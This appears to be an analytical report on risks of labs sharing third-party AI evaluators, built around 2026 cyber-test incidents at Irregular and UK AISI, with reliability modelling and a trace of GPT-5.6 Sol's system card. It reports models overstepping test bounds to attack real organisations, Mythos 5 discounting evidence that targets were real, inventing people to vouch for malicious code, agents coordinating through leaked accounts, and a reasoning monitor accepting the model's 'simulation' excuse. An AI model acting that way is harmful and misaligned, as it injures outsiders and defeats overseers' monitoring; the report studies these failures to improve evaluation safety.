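The companies also explain the open connection differently. OpenAI and Meta called it a misconfiguration. Anthropic used that word too, but also wrote of a "misunderstanding" between itself and its partner. A misconfigured machine is one that Irregular did not set up as it intended. If Irregular and Anthropic instead had different intentions, Irregular could have checked its machines carefully and found nothing wrong. Irregular sometimes allows internet access on purpose, because real attackers have it, and it has promised a clearer process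 for agreeing each test's set-up with customers. This makes a misunderstanding plausible, at least in Anthropic's case.

Each company's account also includes a detail that puts more of the responsibility on the other. Irregular pointed out that the instructions gave the model its target's internal addresses and did not tell it to attack the real domain. Anthropic pointed out that the environment was supposed to be sealed, but acknowledged that its own prompt set no limits on where Claude could look. It also accepted that either company could have prevented the incidents by testing the connection beforehand or watching the logs during the tests.

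Outsiders cannot tell how many organisations the models broke into. The labs' first announcements add up to eight: three reported by Anthropic, three by Google, and one each by OpenAI and Meta. But Irregular wrote that different models attacked the same real domain, so the labs' lists probably overlap, and the labs have not named the victims.

Irregular wrote in its undated account that it had waited to publish until all relevant customers had commented publicly. Google did not comment publicly until September 18, so either Irregular published after that date or it did not count Google as a relevant customer.

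More important, Irregular has not published how many scenarios had an open connection, for how long, or how many of each customer's runs were exposed. The SC Media commentary *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* argues that if an evaluator discovers months later that its set-up was wrong, customers should be able to find out from it which of their runs used the faulty configuration. A lab would need this information to judge whether its published test results were still sound.

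### Was it only a supplier's mistake?

Early commentary blamed the supplier almost entirely. The Next Web's *Three labs, three breaches, one vendor* (2026) called the affair "a single point of failure in how frontier models get tested" and concluded that the story had never been about the models. In Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026), Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, called cutting off internet access a matter of "basic control measures". In July, Anthropic similarly described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which a model does not behave as its developers intend. Anthropic reasoned that Claude had believed it was in a simulation because Anthropic had told it so.

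By September Anthropic had changed its mind, after rereading the models' reasoning more carefully, examining their internal activity and restarting the original runs from various points with altered evidence. It concluded that the models had been biased towards believing the internet was simulated and had been reckless in pursuing the task.

The clearest case was Claude Mythos 5. When Anthropic edited the record to make it more obvious that the systems were real, the model acknowledged more possible harm but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same computer output without the preceding context were much more likely to take it as a sign of a real system. This suggests that the evidence was clear enough and that the model discounted it because it was in the middle of a task.

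Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, identified its target as a real company but treated the company as part of the exercise. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. An unreleased research model stopped without prompting after it identified its target as a real system. In July, Anthropic had treated this as a hopeful sign that newer models behaved better. In the reruns, however, the same model usually continued the attack, so it may have stopped the first time by chance.

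That result is a reason for caution about Google's account. Heather Adkins, Google's vice-president of security engineering, said that Gemini had stopped in all three cases and had acted appropriately. Google compared the episode to a bug bounty, but companies that run bug bounties invite researchers to look for weaknesses and report them. The affected companies had not invited any testing, and Gemini was already in their systems when it stopped. It is encouraging that Gemini stopped all three times, but one of Anthropic's models also ended a run well, and that result did not hold up when Anthropic repeated the run.

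Irregular did not think the incident revealed anything notable about any particular model, since the real site lacked common protections and most frontier models could have broken into it. This is a reasonable point about the models' abilities, but Anthropic found large differences among its own models in whether they chose to attack a site they had good reason to think was real.

Anthropic still believes that none of the incidents would have occurred if the environments had been isolated as intended. But the open connection did not make the break-ins inevitable, since the models stayed within the simulation in the great majority of runs. The supplier's error allowed a weakness in the models to harm outsiders, and Anthropic's own testing before release had not shown how severe that weakness was.

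### Two other incidents with different causes

News reports in the summer of 2026 often conflated the Irregular case with two other incidents. For example, The Next Web listed the Hugging Face break-in as OpenAI's part of the Irregular case, although OpenAI had said the two were separate.

The Hugging Face incident arose in OpenAI's own internal testing, where models escaped a sealed environment by exploiting a previously unknown software flaw. Irregular, by contrast, could have prevented its incidents by closing a connection that should never have been open. Having several outside evaluators instead of one would have made no difference to the Hugging Face incident, since no outside evaluator was involved.

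The other incident happened at UK AISI, which disclosed it on August 4 in its *Incident Report* (2026). The institute was testing a new simulated network by running seven models on it and on an older one, for 122 runs in all. It had deliberately enabled internet access so that the models could download tools as a human attacker would. In 10 of the runs, models went beyond the exercise and acted against real people and organisations. UK AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to vouch for the code, which a human maintainer rejected. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm, but it judged that harm had been narrowly avoided in several cases.

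Ten runs in 122 is about 1 in 12, and for Mythos 5 alone the rate was 9 in 43, or about 1 in 5. The overall rate is far higher than those from Anthropic and Irregular, but the comparison is not fair. All of UK AISI's runs were from a single difficult exercise with internet access, while Anthropic's 141,006 covered many kinds of test. In several of UK AISI's runs, an error in the instructions also led the model to conclude that it had no legitimate way to succeed. The 10 runs were also not independent. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left.

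OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had used a login token that another lab's agent, presumably Mythos 5, had left in public view. When an evaluator tests rival labs' models side by side, one company's model can therefore affect another company's results.

UK AISI caught its problem much sooner than Irregular caught its own. The misconduct began on July 25, and on July 28 the institute's security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems and shut the tests down within about an hour. But the team relied on general security monitoring and had no system for watching the evaluation itself. The institute admitted that it had accepted open internet access as a reasonable risk with earlier models and had not revisited the decision quickly enough as models improved. UK AISI is a public body with deep access and a strong reputation, so commercial pressure or a small firm's lack of resources alone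 cannot explain the failure at Irregular.

Anthropic and UK AISI both examined the transcripts afterwards and took a severe view of Mythos 5. Anthropic judged the behaviour to be severe overreach and dishonesty, according to Arghire's October 2026 article *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack*. UK AISI's follow-up found that the model attacked just as often when testers told it explicitly that a real person was on the other side, according to TecnoAndroid's *Claude Mythos 5 attacca GitHub durante un test di sicurezza*. In Anthropic's reruns of the Irregular case, by contrast, unambiguous evidence did stop the model, though the different tasks may explain the different results.

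### Repairs and reviews

Semafor, citing a person familiar with the matter, reported on August 7 that Irregular had cut off internet access for every model it tests and would not restore it until it had a new way to contain them. Irregular itself has announced that its staff will read more of the models' activity by hand and that an internal team will challenge the company's assumptions about containment. It also wants to recheck invented names before every run, because somebody can register a matching domain after the test is built.

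Turning off the internet is an effective repair, but Irregular maintains that some tests need a connection to be realistic. Its offline tests may therefore underestimate what a model could do for a real attacker, and scores from before and after the change may not be comparable. UK AISI, facing the same choice, planned in August to keep internet access where testers could justify it, with finer controls. By November, according to TecnoAndroid, it had decided to run future evaluations offline.

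Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of its unreleased models, then resumed them under new rules set out in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). An evaluator that works with reduced cyber safeguards should now keep the internet off by default and verify this before each evaluation. It should first have the model try to break out of the test environment under close supervision, and confirm that the challenge is solvable, because models that cannot find a legitimate solution tend to look for illegitimate ones. The instructions must state what is off limits in the form of a command. If somebody has left a connection open, the statement "You do not have internet access" is false and the model may try to explain it away, but the order "You should not access the internet" still applies.

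Finally, software must watch each run and end it if the model goes out of bounds, but this software can fail. When Anthropic tested its new monitors on the old transcripts, those that block actions as they happen caught the behaviour reliably. But a monitor that reads the model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because it also accepted the model's argument that everything was simulated.

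Anthropic acknowledged that it had contributed to the failure by relying largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment, and by generally reviewing only a sample of transcripts afterwards. It had spent the spring tightening security across the company but had missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". When it checked its internal test environments, it found configuration errors there too. Its models had used some of these errors, though without compromising any outside system. A lab could therefore still face the problem if it ran all its hacking tests in-house.

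Irregular also promised a white paper on how to run cyber evaluations safely, and OpenAI said it would take part. The paper does not appear to have come out by early December 2026, four months after OpenAI announced it. Irregular's fullest account of the failure so far is its undated post.

No report seems to have appeared yet from METR's independent investigation of Anthropic's hacking incidents, either. Anthropic announced in September that it had signed an agreement giving METR wide access to transcripts and to employees, who may share confidential information. The initial term was eight weeks, with an option to extend. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, examines how far AI is speeding up the company's research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* confirms that this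 study is separate from the investigation of the incidents.

METR's review may establish what Claude did and why. It is less likely to establish what went wrong at Irregular, because Anthropic described access to its own transcripts and staff but did not mention Irregular's machines or records. UK AISI also wants METR to review its incident, and METR had already investigated the Hugging Face break-in at OpenAI, publishing its findings on August 26, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. Several labs discovered over the summer that they depended on the same evaluator, and two of them, along with a government institute, then turned to METR, a small nonprofit, to find out what had happened.

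## How is a shared evaluator riskier than separate ones, and how is it safer?

Irregular's faulty set-up reached four labs because all four were its customers. If each lab had hired a different evaluator, one mistake would have reached only one lab, but any of the four evaluators could have made one. Sharing an evaluator means fewer failures, each of which reaches more labs. Whether that is better depends on how skilled the evaluators are and how independent separate ones would really be.

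### Three labs and an invented failure rate

Nobody has published failure rates for AI evaluators, so the probabilities in this section are illustrative. Suppose every evaluator has a 5% chance each year of a serious failure, such as a leaking test environment or a badly wrong score, and that a failure affects every lab the evaluator serves.

If three labs use separate evaluators that fail independently, each with a 0.05 chance of failing in a given year, the chance that all three labs are affected in the same year is 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.000125, or once in 8,000 years. If they share one such evaluator, all three are affected whenever it fails, so the chance is 0.05, or once in 20 years, which is 400 times as high.

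A shared evaluator does, however, lower the chance that at least one lab is affected. The probability that three separate evaluators all get through the year without a failure is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.857, so the chance that at least one lab is affected is about 0.143. With a shared evaluator, it is 0.05. The expected number of affected labs is 0.15 a year in both cases, because failures are rarer with a shared evaluator but affect all three labs at once.

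Bunching makes no difference if the harm adds up, as when each leaking environment injures different outsiders. It matters if losing three results at once is more than three times as bad as losing one. A regulator who learns that one lab's hacking results are invalid can still look at the other two labs' results, but has no valid results left if all three are invalid. An insurer that covers all three labs also has reason to dislike bunching.

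### Separate evaluators are only partly independent

The figure of 0.000125 is right only if the evaluators fail independently. Reliability engineers rarely assume this about backup equipment. Many use the beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975. In *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, Rausand and Lundteigen call it the most widely accepted approach. The model divides a component's failures into those that affect it alone and those that affect all the components at once. Beta is the fraction that affect all of them.

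With a beta of 0.2, each evaluator's 0.05 chance of failure consists of 0.01 from common causes and 0.04 from causes specific to that evaluator. All three fail together with probability 0.01 + 0.04 × 0.04 × 0.04, or about 0.010. This is a fifth of the probability that a shared evaluator fails, but 80 times the probability that three fully independent evaluators all fail. Almost all of it comes from common causes, so adding a fourth or fifth evaluator would hardly reduce it.

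The model is crude because it assumes that a common cause always affects every component, when a real one might affect two labs and not the third. The value of beta is also a guess. Rausand and Lundteigen describe a standard checklist for industrial safety equipment that gives values between 0.5% and 10%, and an older one that gives values up to 30%. A beta of 0.2 is high by those standards, but it could be too low for AI evaluators because they have a lot in common.

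Engineers distinguish the root cause of a failure from the coupling factor, a shared feature that lets one cause affect several components. Rausand and Lundteigen's examples of coupling factors include shared software, procedures, staff and environment. For evaluators, one coupling factor is the test itself, such as the virology questions that OpenAI and SecureBio both used.

Another is the software that evaluators use to analyse results. After the Hugging Face break-in, two METR staff and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated at OpenAI. They had so much material that they had to "heavily delegate" their analysis to AI agents, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). One of the investigators, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. If several evaluators use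 the same model to read transcripts, they could all miss misconduct that the model fails to recognise.

*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) applies the beta-factor model to this problem. It also calculates that n auditors whose misses have a correlation of ρ are equivalent to n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, three auditors are equivalent to one and a half independent ones, and even a thousand are equivalent to just under two. The paper cites a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families provided only about two independent votes. The formula treats auditors as interchangeable, which real organisations are not. Also, a human who rechecks a result by hand does not share the AI's components.

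*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) measured how often pairs of AI agents failed on the same missions. When both agents ran on the same model, one failed 39.4% of the time and the other 37.2%. They failed together on 36.3% of missions, compared with about 14.6% if their failures had been independent. These figures seem to come from a set-up in which the first agent handed its work to the second, so some of the overlap is bad work being passed on. But when agents from different vendors worked in parallel, the odds that one failed were still about 18 times higher if the other had failed. Switching vendors reduced the dependence without removing it, which fits the warning in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that separately developed models may process information in similar ways and so share weaknesses.

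Even evaluators with no tools in common can fail together, because some problems are hard for everyone. Ghanem and Al-Bander recount a classic experiment by Knight and Leveson, in which 27 versions of a program, written independently to the same specification, failed together far more often than chance would predict. One problem that is hard for all AI evaluators is a model that recognises a test and behaves well until it ends. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that people have not worked out how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI effectively. Hiring more evaluators does not fill that gap, because they all rely on the same science.

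The model under test can also be a coupling factor. The internet connections at Irregular and UK AISI were open for different reasons, but Claude Mythos 5 went after real targets at both.

### The case for concentration

So far, every evaluator has had the same chance of failure. In practice, spreading the work over more firms probably means giving some of it to less experienced ones. Suppose the labs can either share one specialist with a 0.02 chance of failure or use three weaker firms with a 0.10 chance each. The table compares these choices with the earlier ones.

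| Arrangement (illustrative) | All three labs affected | At least one affected | Expected number affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three separate evaluators at 0.05, independent | 0.000125 | 0.143 | 0.15 |
| Three separate evaluators at 0.05, beta of 0.2 | 0.010 | 0.125 | 0.15 |
| One shared evaluator at 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Three weaker firms at 0.10, independent | 0.001 | 0.271 | 0.30 |
| Three weaker firms at 0.10, beta of 0.2 | 0.021 | 0.241 | 0.30 |
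| One shared specialist at 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.06 |

The specialist's failures affect a fifth as many labs on average. The weaker firms' one advantage, if they are fully independent, is that they are much less likely to all fail at once. With a beta of 0.2 they lose this advantage, because common causes alone make them fail together with probability 0.02, the same as the specialist's failure rate. Roughly, a shared specialist is better on every measure if its failure rate is lower than beta times the weaker firms' failure rate. Three firms that use the same borrowed benchmark and the same AI model to read transcripts could easily have a beta high enough to meet this condition.

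A shared evaluator also makes rival models easier to compare. If one firm gives three labs' models the same tasks, tools and time limits, a difference in scores probably reflects the models, whereas if three firms each use their own test, it could just as well reflect the tests. The comparison remains fairly reliable even if the shared test is flawed. A test that inflates every model's score by ten points leaves their ranking unchanged, although each lab might wrongly conclude that its model had crossed a danger threshold.

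Finally, a shared evaluator has more customers who could find a fault in its work, and only one of them needs to find it. Suppose each lab has a 10% chance per month of noticing a fault. A lab with its own evaluator would take ten months on average to notice it. Three labs that share an evaluator, check separately and report what they find would take under four, and one repair would protect them all. Irregular's fault still went unnoticed for months, because the labs were barely checking. Sharing an evaluator gives each lab a reason to assume that another has checked.

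If two separate evaluators test similar models and get very different results, the difference is a sign that one of the tests may be wrong. A shared evaluator lacks this check because it would tend to make the same mistake on both models.

### Ways to fail

A single failure rate combines very different kinds of failure. Some spoil results that labs have already published, while others only prevent new ones.

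| What goes wrong | Effect on the evaluator's clients | What happens to earlier results |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong set-up | Models may attack outsiders, or scores may be invalid, for every client that used the environment | Doubtful until someone works out which runs were exposed |
| Flawed method | Every client's score is wrong, probably in the same direction | Wrong, including those in published system cards |
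| Data breach | Rivals or criminals may get several labs' secrets at once, along with the private test tasks | Still valid, but the leaked tasks are no use for future models |
| Insolvency | Testing stops for everyone, perhaps just before a launch | Valid, but perhaps nobody can repeat them |
| Acquisition by a lab or investor | Rivals of the new owner leave or lose the service | Valid, though later ones will look biased |
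| Loss of access | The evaluator can no longer test one lab's models, or any lab's | Valid, but they go out of date |
| Loss of political standing | Regulators or the public stop accepting the evaluator's word | Unchanged in quality, but less persuasive |

A flawed method may be the hardest of these to notice, because nothing visibly breaks. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) describes evaluation as shared measurement infrastructure on which developers, customers, funders and regulators base decisions. It cites Singh and colleagues (2025), who documented manipulation of leaderboards. Meta had privately tested 27 variants of its models on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard on which users compare models' answers. A developer that tries many variants and publishes the best score will look better than it should, because some of that score is luck. Everyone who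 uses the leaderboard to choose a model then relies on the same inflated score.

#### When a lab buys the supplier

In February 2025, the US AI Safety Institute, CAISI's forerunner, chose Scale AI as the first outside evaluator to test models on its behalf, according to FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation*. Scale, whose main business was preparing training data for AI, promoted the arrangement as more efficient. According to Scale AI's *Scale Selected as First Independent Evaluator for US AISI*, developers could test a model once and share the results with a network of government institutes.

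Four months later Meta invested $14.3 billion in Scale for a 49% stake and hired its chief executive. The government's first outside evaluator was now nearly half owned by a company it might have to evaluate. Scale's data customers worried that Meta would learn what they were working on. Fortune (2025) reported that Google, Scale's largest customer, planned to leave, and that Microsoft and xAI were looking to pull back.

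OpenAI left too, but Metz (2025), in *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup's Meta deal*, reported a spokesperson's statement that OpenAI had already been winding down the work because it needed more specialised data, and that Scale supplied only a small fraction of its needs. Days earlier, OpenAI's chief financial officer had said that the company meant to keep working with Scale. So the deal did not cause every departure, though the timing suggests that it sped some up. Customers could leave quickly because other companies sold similar data. It would be much harder for a lab to leave its only outside tester for hacking.

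A purchase can also end the service. Humanloop (2025), which ran a platform for testing AI applications, announced on August 13 that it was joining Anthropic and would shut the platform down on September 8, giving customers 26 days to export their data before losing it permanently. Neptune, which makes tools for tracking a model's progress during training, gave its customers three months to leave after OpenAI agreed to buy it. OpenAI planned to keep the tools for its own use and wind down other companies' access, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Buys Polish Startup Neptune to Improve AI Modeling* (2025). Neither company was a third-party evaluator of frontier models, and the clients of such an evaluator would lose more than software.

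Promptfoo, a testing company that OpenAI agreed to buy, is a counterexample. More than a quarter of Fortune 500 companies trusted its tools. OpenAI said it would keep developing the open-source version, and Promptfoo promised to keep supporting other developers' models. If OpenAI changed its mind, users would still have the existing code. Irregular's customers don't have that protection, since its tests are valuable partly because they are secret.

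There seems to be no record of an AI evaluator going bankrupt. The Humanloop and Neptune closures are the closest guide to what clients would face in a bankruptcy, but they probably understate the disruption, since both companies had buyers who could afford an orderly shutdown.

#### When hackers reach the supplier

As OpenAI moved away from Scale, it turned to Mercor, among other companies. Mercor recruits doctors, lawyers and other experts to produce training data, and by early 2026 its clients had included Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In March, hackers stole about four terabytes of data from Mercor, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026). The theft may have exposed how several competing labs select data and train their models. Meta paused its work with Mercor indefinitely, while OpenAI investigated but kept its projects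 going.

The weakness was in LiteLLM, free software that connects applications to AI models. The attackers published two malicious versions, which were available for about 40 minutes, and Mercor called itself "one of thousands of companies" affected. So a lab that had split its work between Mercor and a competitor might have been exposed through both, if the competitor also used LiteLLM.

It happened again in October 2026. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) attributes the attack to a key that LiteLLM had accidentally exposed in May and never cancelled. Users downloaded the poisoned package about 49,000 times. Evaluators need to connect their tests to many models, so they are likely to use this kind of software. A client that wants to know how independent two evaluators are should ask both what software they run on.

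### What would redundancy cost?

When three labs use three separate evaluators, each lab still relies on one firm and has the same 0.05 chance of a failure as before. To have redundancy in the usual sense, a lab needs a second evaluator testing its model for the same danger.

If a wrong result does damage only when every evaluator gets it wrong, adding a second evaluator reduces the chance of damage from 0.05 to 0.0025, assuming their errors are independent. With a beta of 0.2, the chance falls to about 0.012. This is still a large improvement, but a third evaluator would only reduce it to about 0.010. Once there are two evaluators, making them less alike is a better use of money than hiring more.

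Adding a second evaluator raises the chance that at least one test environment leaks from 0.05 to about 0.09, because a secure environment can't contain a model running in another one. If Anthropic had hired a second evaluator to test Claude's hacking in January 2026, it would have had a better check on the scores, but also one more environment from which Claude could attack a real company.

Adding a second evaluator requires another contract, more computing power and another group of scarce specialists. It also produces more false alarms. If each evaluator independently reports a danger wrongly 5% of the time, the chance that at least one does so is nearly 10%, and someone has to work out which of them is right.

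Labs also fear leaks. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that they have discussed barring an evaluator embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. Such a rule would break up the shared dependence, at least for embedded work. It would also stop the best evaluator from serving more than one lab, which could leave the others with the weaker firms in the table.

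Having several evaluators is not enough to catch one evaluator's mistakes if they all do different jobs. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes the agreements OpenAI signed with four evaluators in November 2026. Apollo Research will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers, and Goodfire will analyse models during training. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Together they should find more kinds of problem than one evaluator would. But apart from some overlap between Apollo and METR, none of them is repeating another's work, so a mistake by Goodfire would probably go uncorrected.

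#### Running the same test twice

Duplicate runs are simpler to arrange. An evaluator that repeats its own test in the same environment can find out how much of a score was due to chance, but it will repeat any error in the set-up. Another team running the same tasks on its own machines can also catch set-up errors, but not flaws in the tasks themselves.

Either kind roughly doubles the computing bill and takes time that evaluators often don't have before a launch. Kalkar and colleagues list avoiding unnecessary duplication among the benefits of good institutional design, because evaluations use so much time and so many resources. Duplicating hacking tests also makes a break-in more likely. At a break-in rate of 1 in 10,000 runs, doubling a batch from 5,000 runs to 10,000 raises the chance of at least one break-in from 39% to 63%. It makes sense to save duplicate runs for results that could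 change a decision, such as a score just below a danger threshold.

#### Checking the environment before each run

A second evaluator weakens the coupling between failures, while a check before each run removes a root cause. Rausand and Lundteigen point out that such measures prevent independent failures as well as common ones, so they help whether or not the labs share an evaluator. If set-up errors cause half of an evaluator's failures and a check catches 80% of those, the failure rate falls from 0.05 to 0.03, and all the clients of a shared evaluator benefit.

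These checks reduce the risk of wrong results less than a second evaluator does, but they are far cheaper. An automatic test for an open internet connection should take minutes. The main burdens are writing and updating the tests, and delaying a run when one fails. Unlike a second evaluator, the checks also make break-ins less likely, and they are the obvious first remedy for the fault that Irregular had.

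These checks catch only mistakes that someone has thought of. UK AISI would have passed a check that its connection was set up as intended, because it had opened the connection on purpose. If the evaluator and the lab disagree about what the environment should be, the evaluator can pass its own check and still be wrong, so the lab needs to run one too. Matt Fredrikson, the chief executive of Gray Swan, told The Next Web that even an evaluator that follows every best practice "probably" needs new practices.

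#### A public evaluator in reserve

If a private evaluator closed or lost its independence, a government institute could take over its work. This protects against insolvency and acquisition, which environment checks cannot address. It does not necessarily protect against a bad set-up, as UK AISI's own incident showed.

Few institutes may be ready to take over Irregular's work. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) argue that an independent evaluator must be able to run and repeat tests itself, and to keep doing so over time. They examined what all ten members of the international network of AI safety institutes did in its three published joint tests. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. In a 2025 exercise on AI agents, Kenya's institute wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili, but there is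 no record that it ran a model. This doesn't prove that it couldn't have, but network membership is poor evidence that an institute could replace Irregular at short notice.

A reserve has to keep staff, secure computers, up-to-date tasks and agreements with the labs, even when nobody needs it. Scale AI, which was selling an alternative, argued in 2025 that building a government's own testing infrastructure would be "costly and time-consuming". Regular work on real models would keep the institute in practice and give the public some return on its spending, but a fully occupied institute has no spare capacity in an emergency.

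The backup evaluator would also have to handle requests from every client at once. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026), a paper on British companies that depend on the same few AI models, argues that plans for replacing a supplier must take account of the whole sector, which no single company can see. Each of Irregular's customers could name UK AISI as its backup, and each plan would look sensible on its own. If Irregular closed, up to four labs would need UK AISI in the same month, and the institute would have to decide whose model to test first.

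## How does a claim in a safety report trace back to an evaluator?

Switching to a backup evaluator does not change the results a lab has already published, and people still rely on those results. If a test turns out to have been faulty, someone has to work out which published claims it affected. The more details of the test are lost by the time a claim is published, the harder this is.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) is a useful example because readers can compare it with the report Irregular published on the same tests. The card came out on July 9 with three models, the most capable being GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI rated Sol's hacking ability "High" but below "Critical", the top level in its risk framework. The table traces Irregular's results from the test runs to that rating and beyond.

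| Step | Who controls the wording | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| Test runs | Nobody yet, since the logs are private | Nothing |
| Irregular's report | Irregular, within the terms of its contract | Whether its figures agree with the card's |
| System card | OpenAI | Whether it matches Irregular's report, and whether the arithmetic is right |
| Risk rating | OpenAI | Whether the stated reasons fit OpenAI's published definition of "Critical" |
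| Release decision | OpenAI | Which safeguards OpenAI says it added |
| Later documents | Whoever cites the card | Whether the citation matches the card |

An evaluator's contract with a lab can give the lab a say in what the evaluator publishes. METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post on Sol. Irregular did not mention any such approval, so readers cannot tell whether OpenAI had a say in Irregular's wording.

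### From the test runs to the system card

Irregular tested Sol on three sets of tasks. Sol solved 19 of 197 challenges in FrontierCyber, 7 of 11 long attacks in CyScenarioBench, and all 22 Atomic Challenges, which are shorter tasks with a single objective. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* gives the same totals as the card, so OpenAI copied the headline numbers correctly. The match isn't evidence that the numbers are right, because both documents report the same runs.

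The card identifies the model Irregular tested only as "GPT-5.6 Sol", without specifying the version. For SecureBio's biology tests, by contrast, OpenAI specified two pre-release versions and one with the refusals removed, and said the biological content filters were off. Neither OpenAI nor Irregular published the dates of the hacking tests, the number of attempts per challenge, or how much reasoning Sol could do before acting.

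The card describes some of the test conditions differently than Irregular does. According to the card, the results "use GPT-5.6 Sol on Irregular's agent harness", the software that lets a model run commands and use tools. Irregular described its FrontierCyber figures as the success rate of "the strongest-performing agent scaffold", another name for a harness, so it seems to have tried several and reported the best. This is a sensible way to estimate what a capable attacker could do, but someone who read only the card would not know that the figure is a maximum.

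Irregular also warned that it had tested Sol without the cyber protections OpenAI uses for the public model, and that the results were therefore not a direct assessment of the protected model. The card's section on Irregular omits this warning. The omission makes Sol look more dangerous, so OpenAI had no obvious motive for it.

Other changes make Sol look less dangerous. Irregular described a flaw in a widely used database that let an attacker with a read-only account run commands on the server, which could compromise the whole database. The card says read-only users can "modify and delete arbitrary data" but doesn't mention running commands. Irregular also described a flaw in several phone models from one vendor that let a malicious app read, change or delete other apps' files. The card mentions only reading, but places the flaw in "a common mobile operating system". If these are the same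 two flaws, as seems likely, the card understates what an attacker could do with them and may overstate how many phones are at risk.

The card omits one of Irregular's most useful findings, from a test in which Sol had to break out of a sealed environment for running code. Sol found a bug fix that developers had merged 55 minutes before the test began, identified it as probably security-related, and attacked the version that still had the bug. It succeeded five hours after the merge. The fix shipped four days later, in the next release. Sol must have had either live access to the developers' code or a very recent copy, and neither document explains which. The difference matters because of what happened with Irregular's network connections that year.

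The card does give the number of challenges solved at each level of difficulty, which makes checking possible. OpenAI reports that Sol solved 11% of Easy challenges, 12% of Medium and 5% of Hard. The counts are 5 of 44, 10 of 77 and 4 of 67, so someone rounded the percentages down (4 of 67 is 5.97%). The rounding is harmless, but readers couldn't have noticed it without the counts.

Irregular ran 197 challenges on Sol and 205 on its predecessor, GPT-5.5, because some devices were not always available. GPT-5.5 solved 11, or 5.4%, compared with Sol's 9.6%. Irregular called Sol "slightly stronger", and OpenAI changed this to "on-par or slightly stronger". OpenAI's wording is defensible, because if the two models were equally able and each challenge were an independent trial, a gap this large would turn up by chance about one time in ten.

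Gaps like these are normal. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. In 96.5% of cases, the published record lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the prompt format. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their figures differed by more than the study's 5% threshold about half the time.

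### Does the rating rest on Irregular's result?

One way to find out is to strike out the outside result and see whether the developer's stated argument still reaches its conclusion.

The card lists the tests that OpenAI used for each threshold in rating Sol, and Irregular's are not among them. Two tests that OpenAI ran itself support the "High" part of the rating. The "below Critical" part rests mainly on VulnLMP, an internal test in which Sol spent days searching for flaws in well-defended software, including browsers. Sol found promising flaws and got partway to exploiting some of them, but never produced a complete working attack. OpenAI treated that failure as evidence against a "Critical" rating.

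Irregular's finding that Sol had limitations against hardened targets agrees with VulnLMP and makes OpenAI's "below Critical" rating more believable. If Sol had broken into several hardened systems in Irregular's tests, OpenAI would have had trouble defending that rating whatever VulnLMP showed. An outside test can therefore check a rating that does not depend on it, provided the test works. A faulty test that missed this ability would have left the rating unchanged and falsely reassured readers.

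Other claims in the same card do depend on outside evaluators. Irregular is the only source for the claim that GPT-5.5 had already found the most severe of the previously unknown flaws that Sol found. That claim matters because it suggests that releasing Sol added little to what attackers could already do. The card also relies on UK AISI for the judgement that Sol could attack at least small company networks with weak security, once it was inside them. Sol completed a 32-step simulated attack in 7 of 10 attempts, compared with 2 of 10 for GPT-5.5. If UK AISI had set up that simulation wrongly, little else in the card would support the judgement.

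These kinds of claim are much harder to tell apart in the card's opening summary. OpenAI wrote there that Sol and the smaller model Terra were "unable to carry out autonomous, end-to-end attacks against hardened targets" in "cybersecurity testing", but did not specify whose testing. Irregular and UK AISI reported results only for Sol, and OpenAI extended the "below Critical" rating to the two smaller models because they had done worse than Sol on other tests. That inference is reasonable, but a hurried reader could easily conclude that outsiders had tested all three models.

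The release decision depended on safeguards as well as capability. OpenAI argued that its safeguards were strong enough for a model rated "High", but Irregular's tests cannot support that argument because the cyber safeguards were off. OpenAI also made the decision in stages. It first offered GPT-5.6 as a preview and kept testing its safeguards during that period, so some people were using the model before the July card came out.

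For Astra, its next major model, OpenAI described the last step in a little more detail. An internal report on safeguards informed a safety advisory group's recommendation and then the leadership's decision. The public gets a summary of that report, which shows the evidence OpenAI cites but not how much weight the decision-makers gave to any of it.

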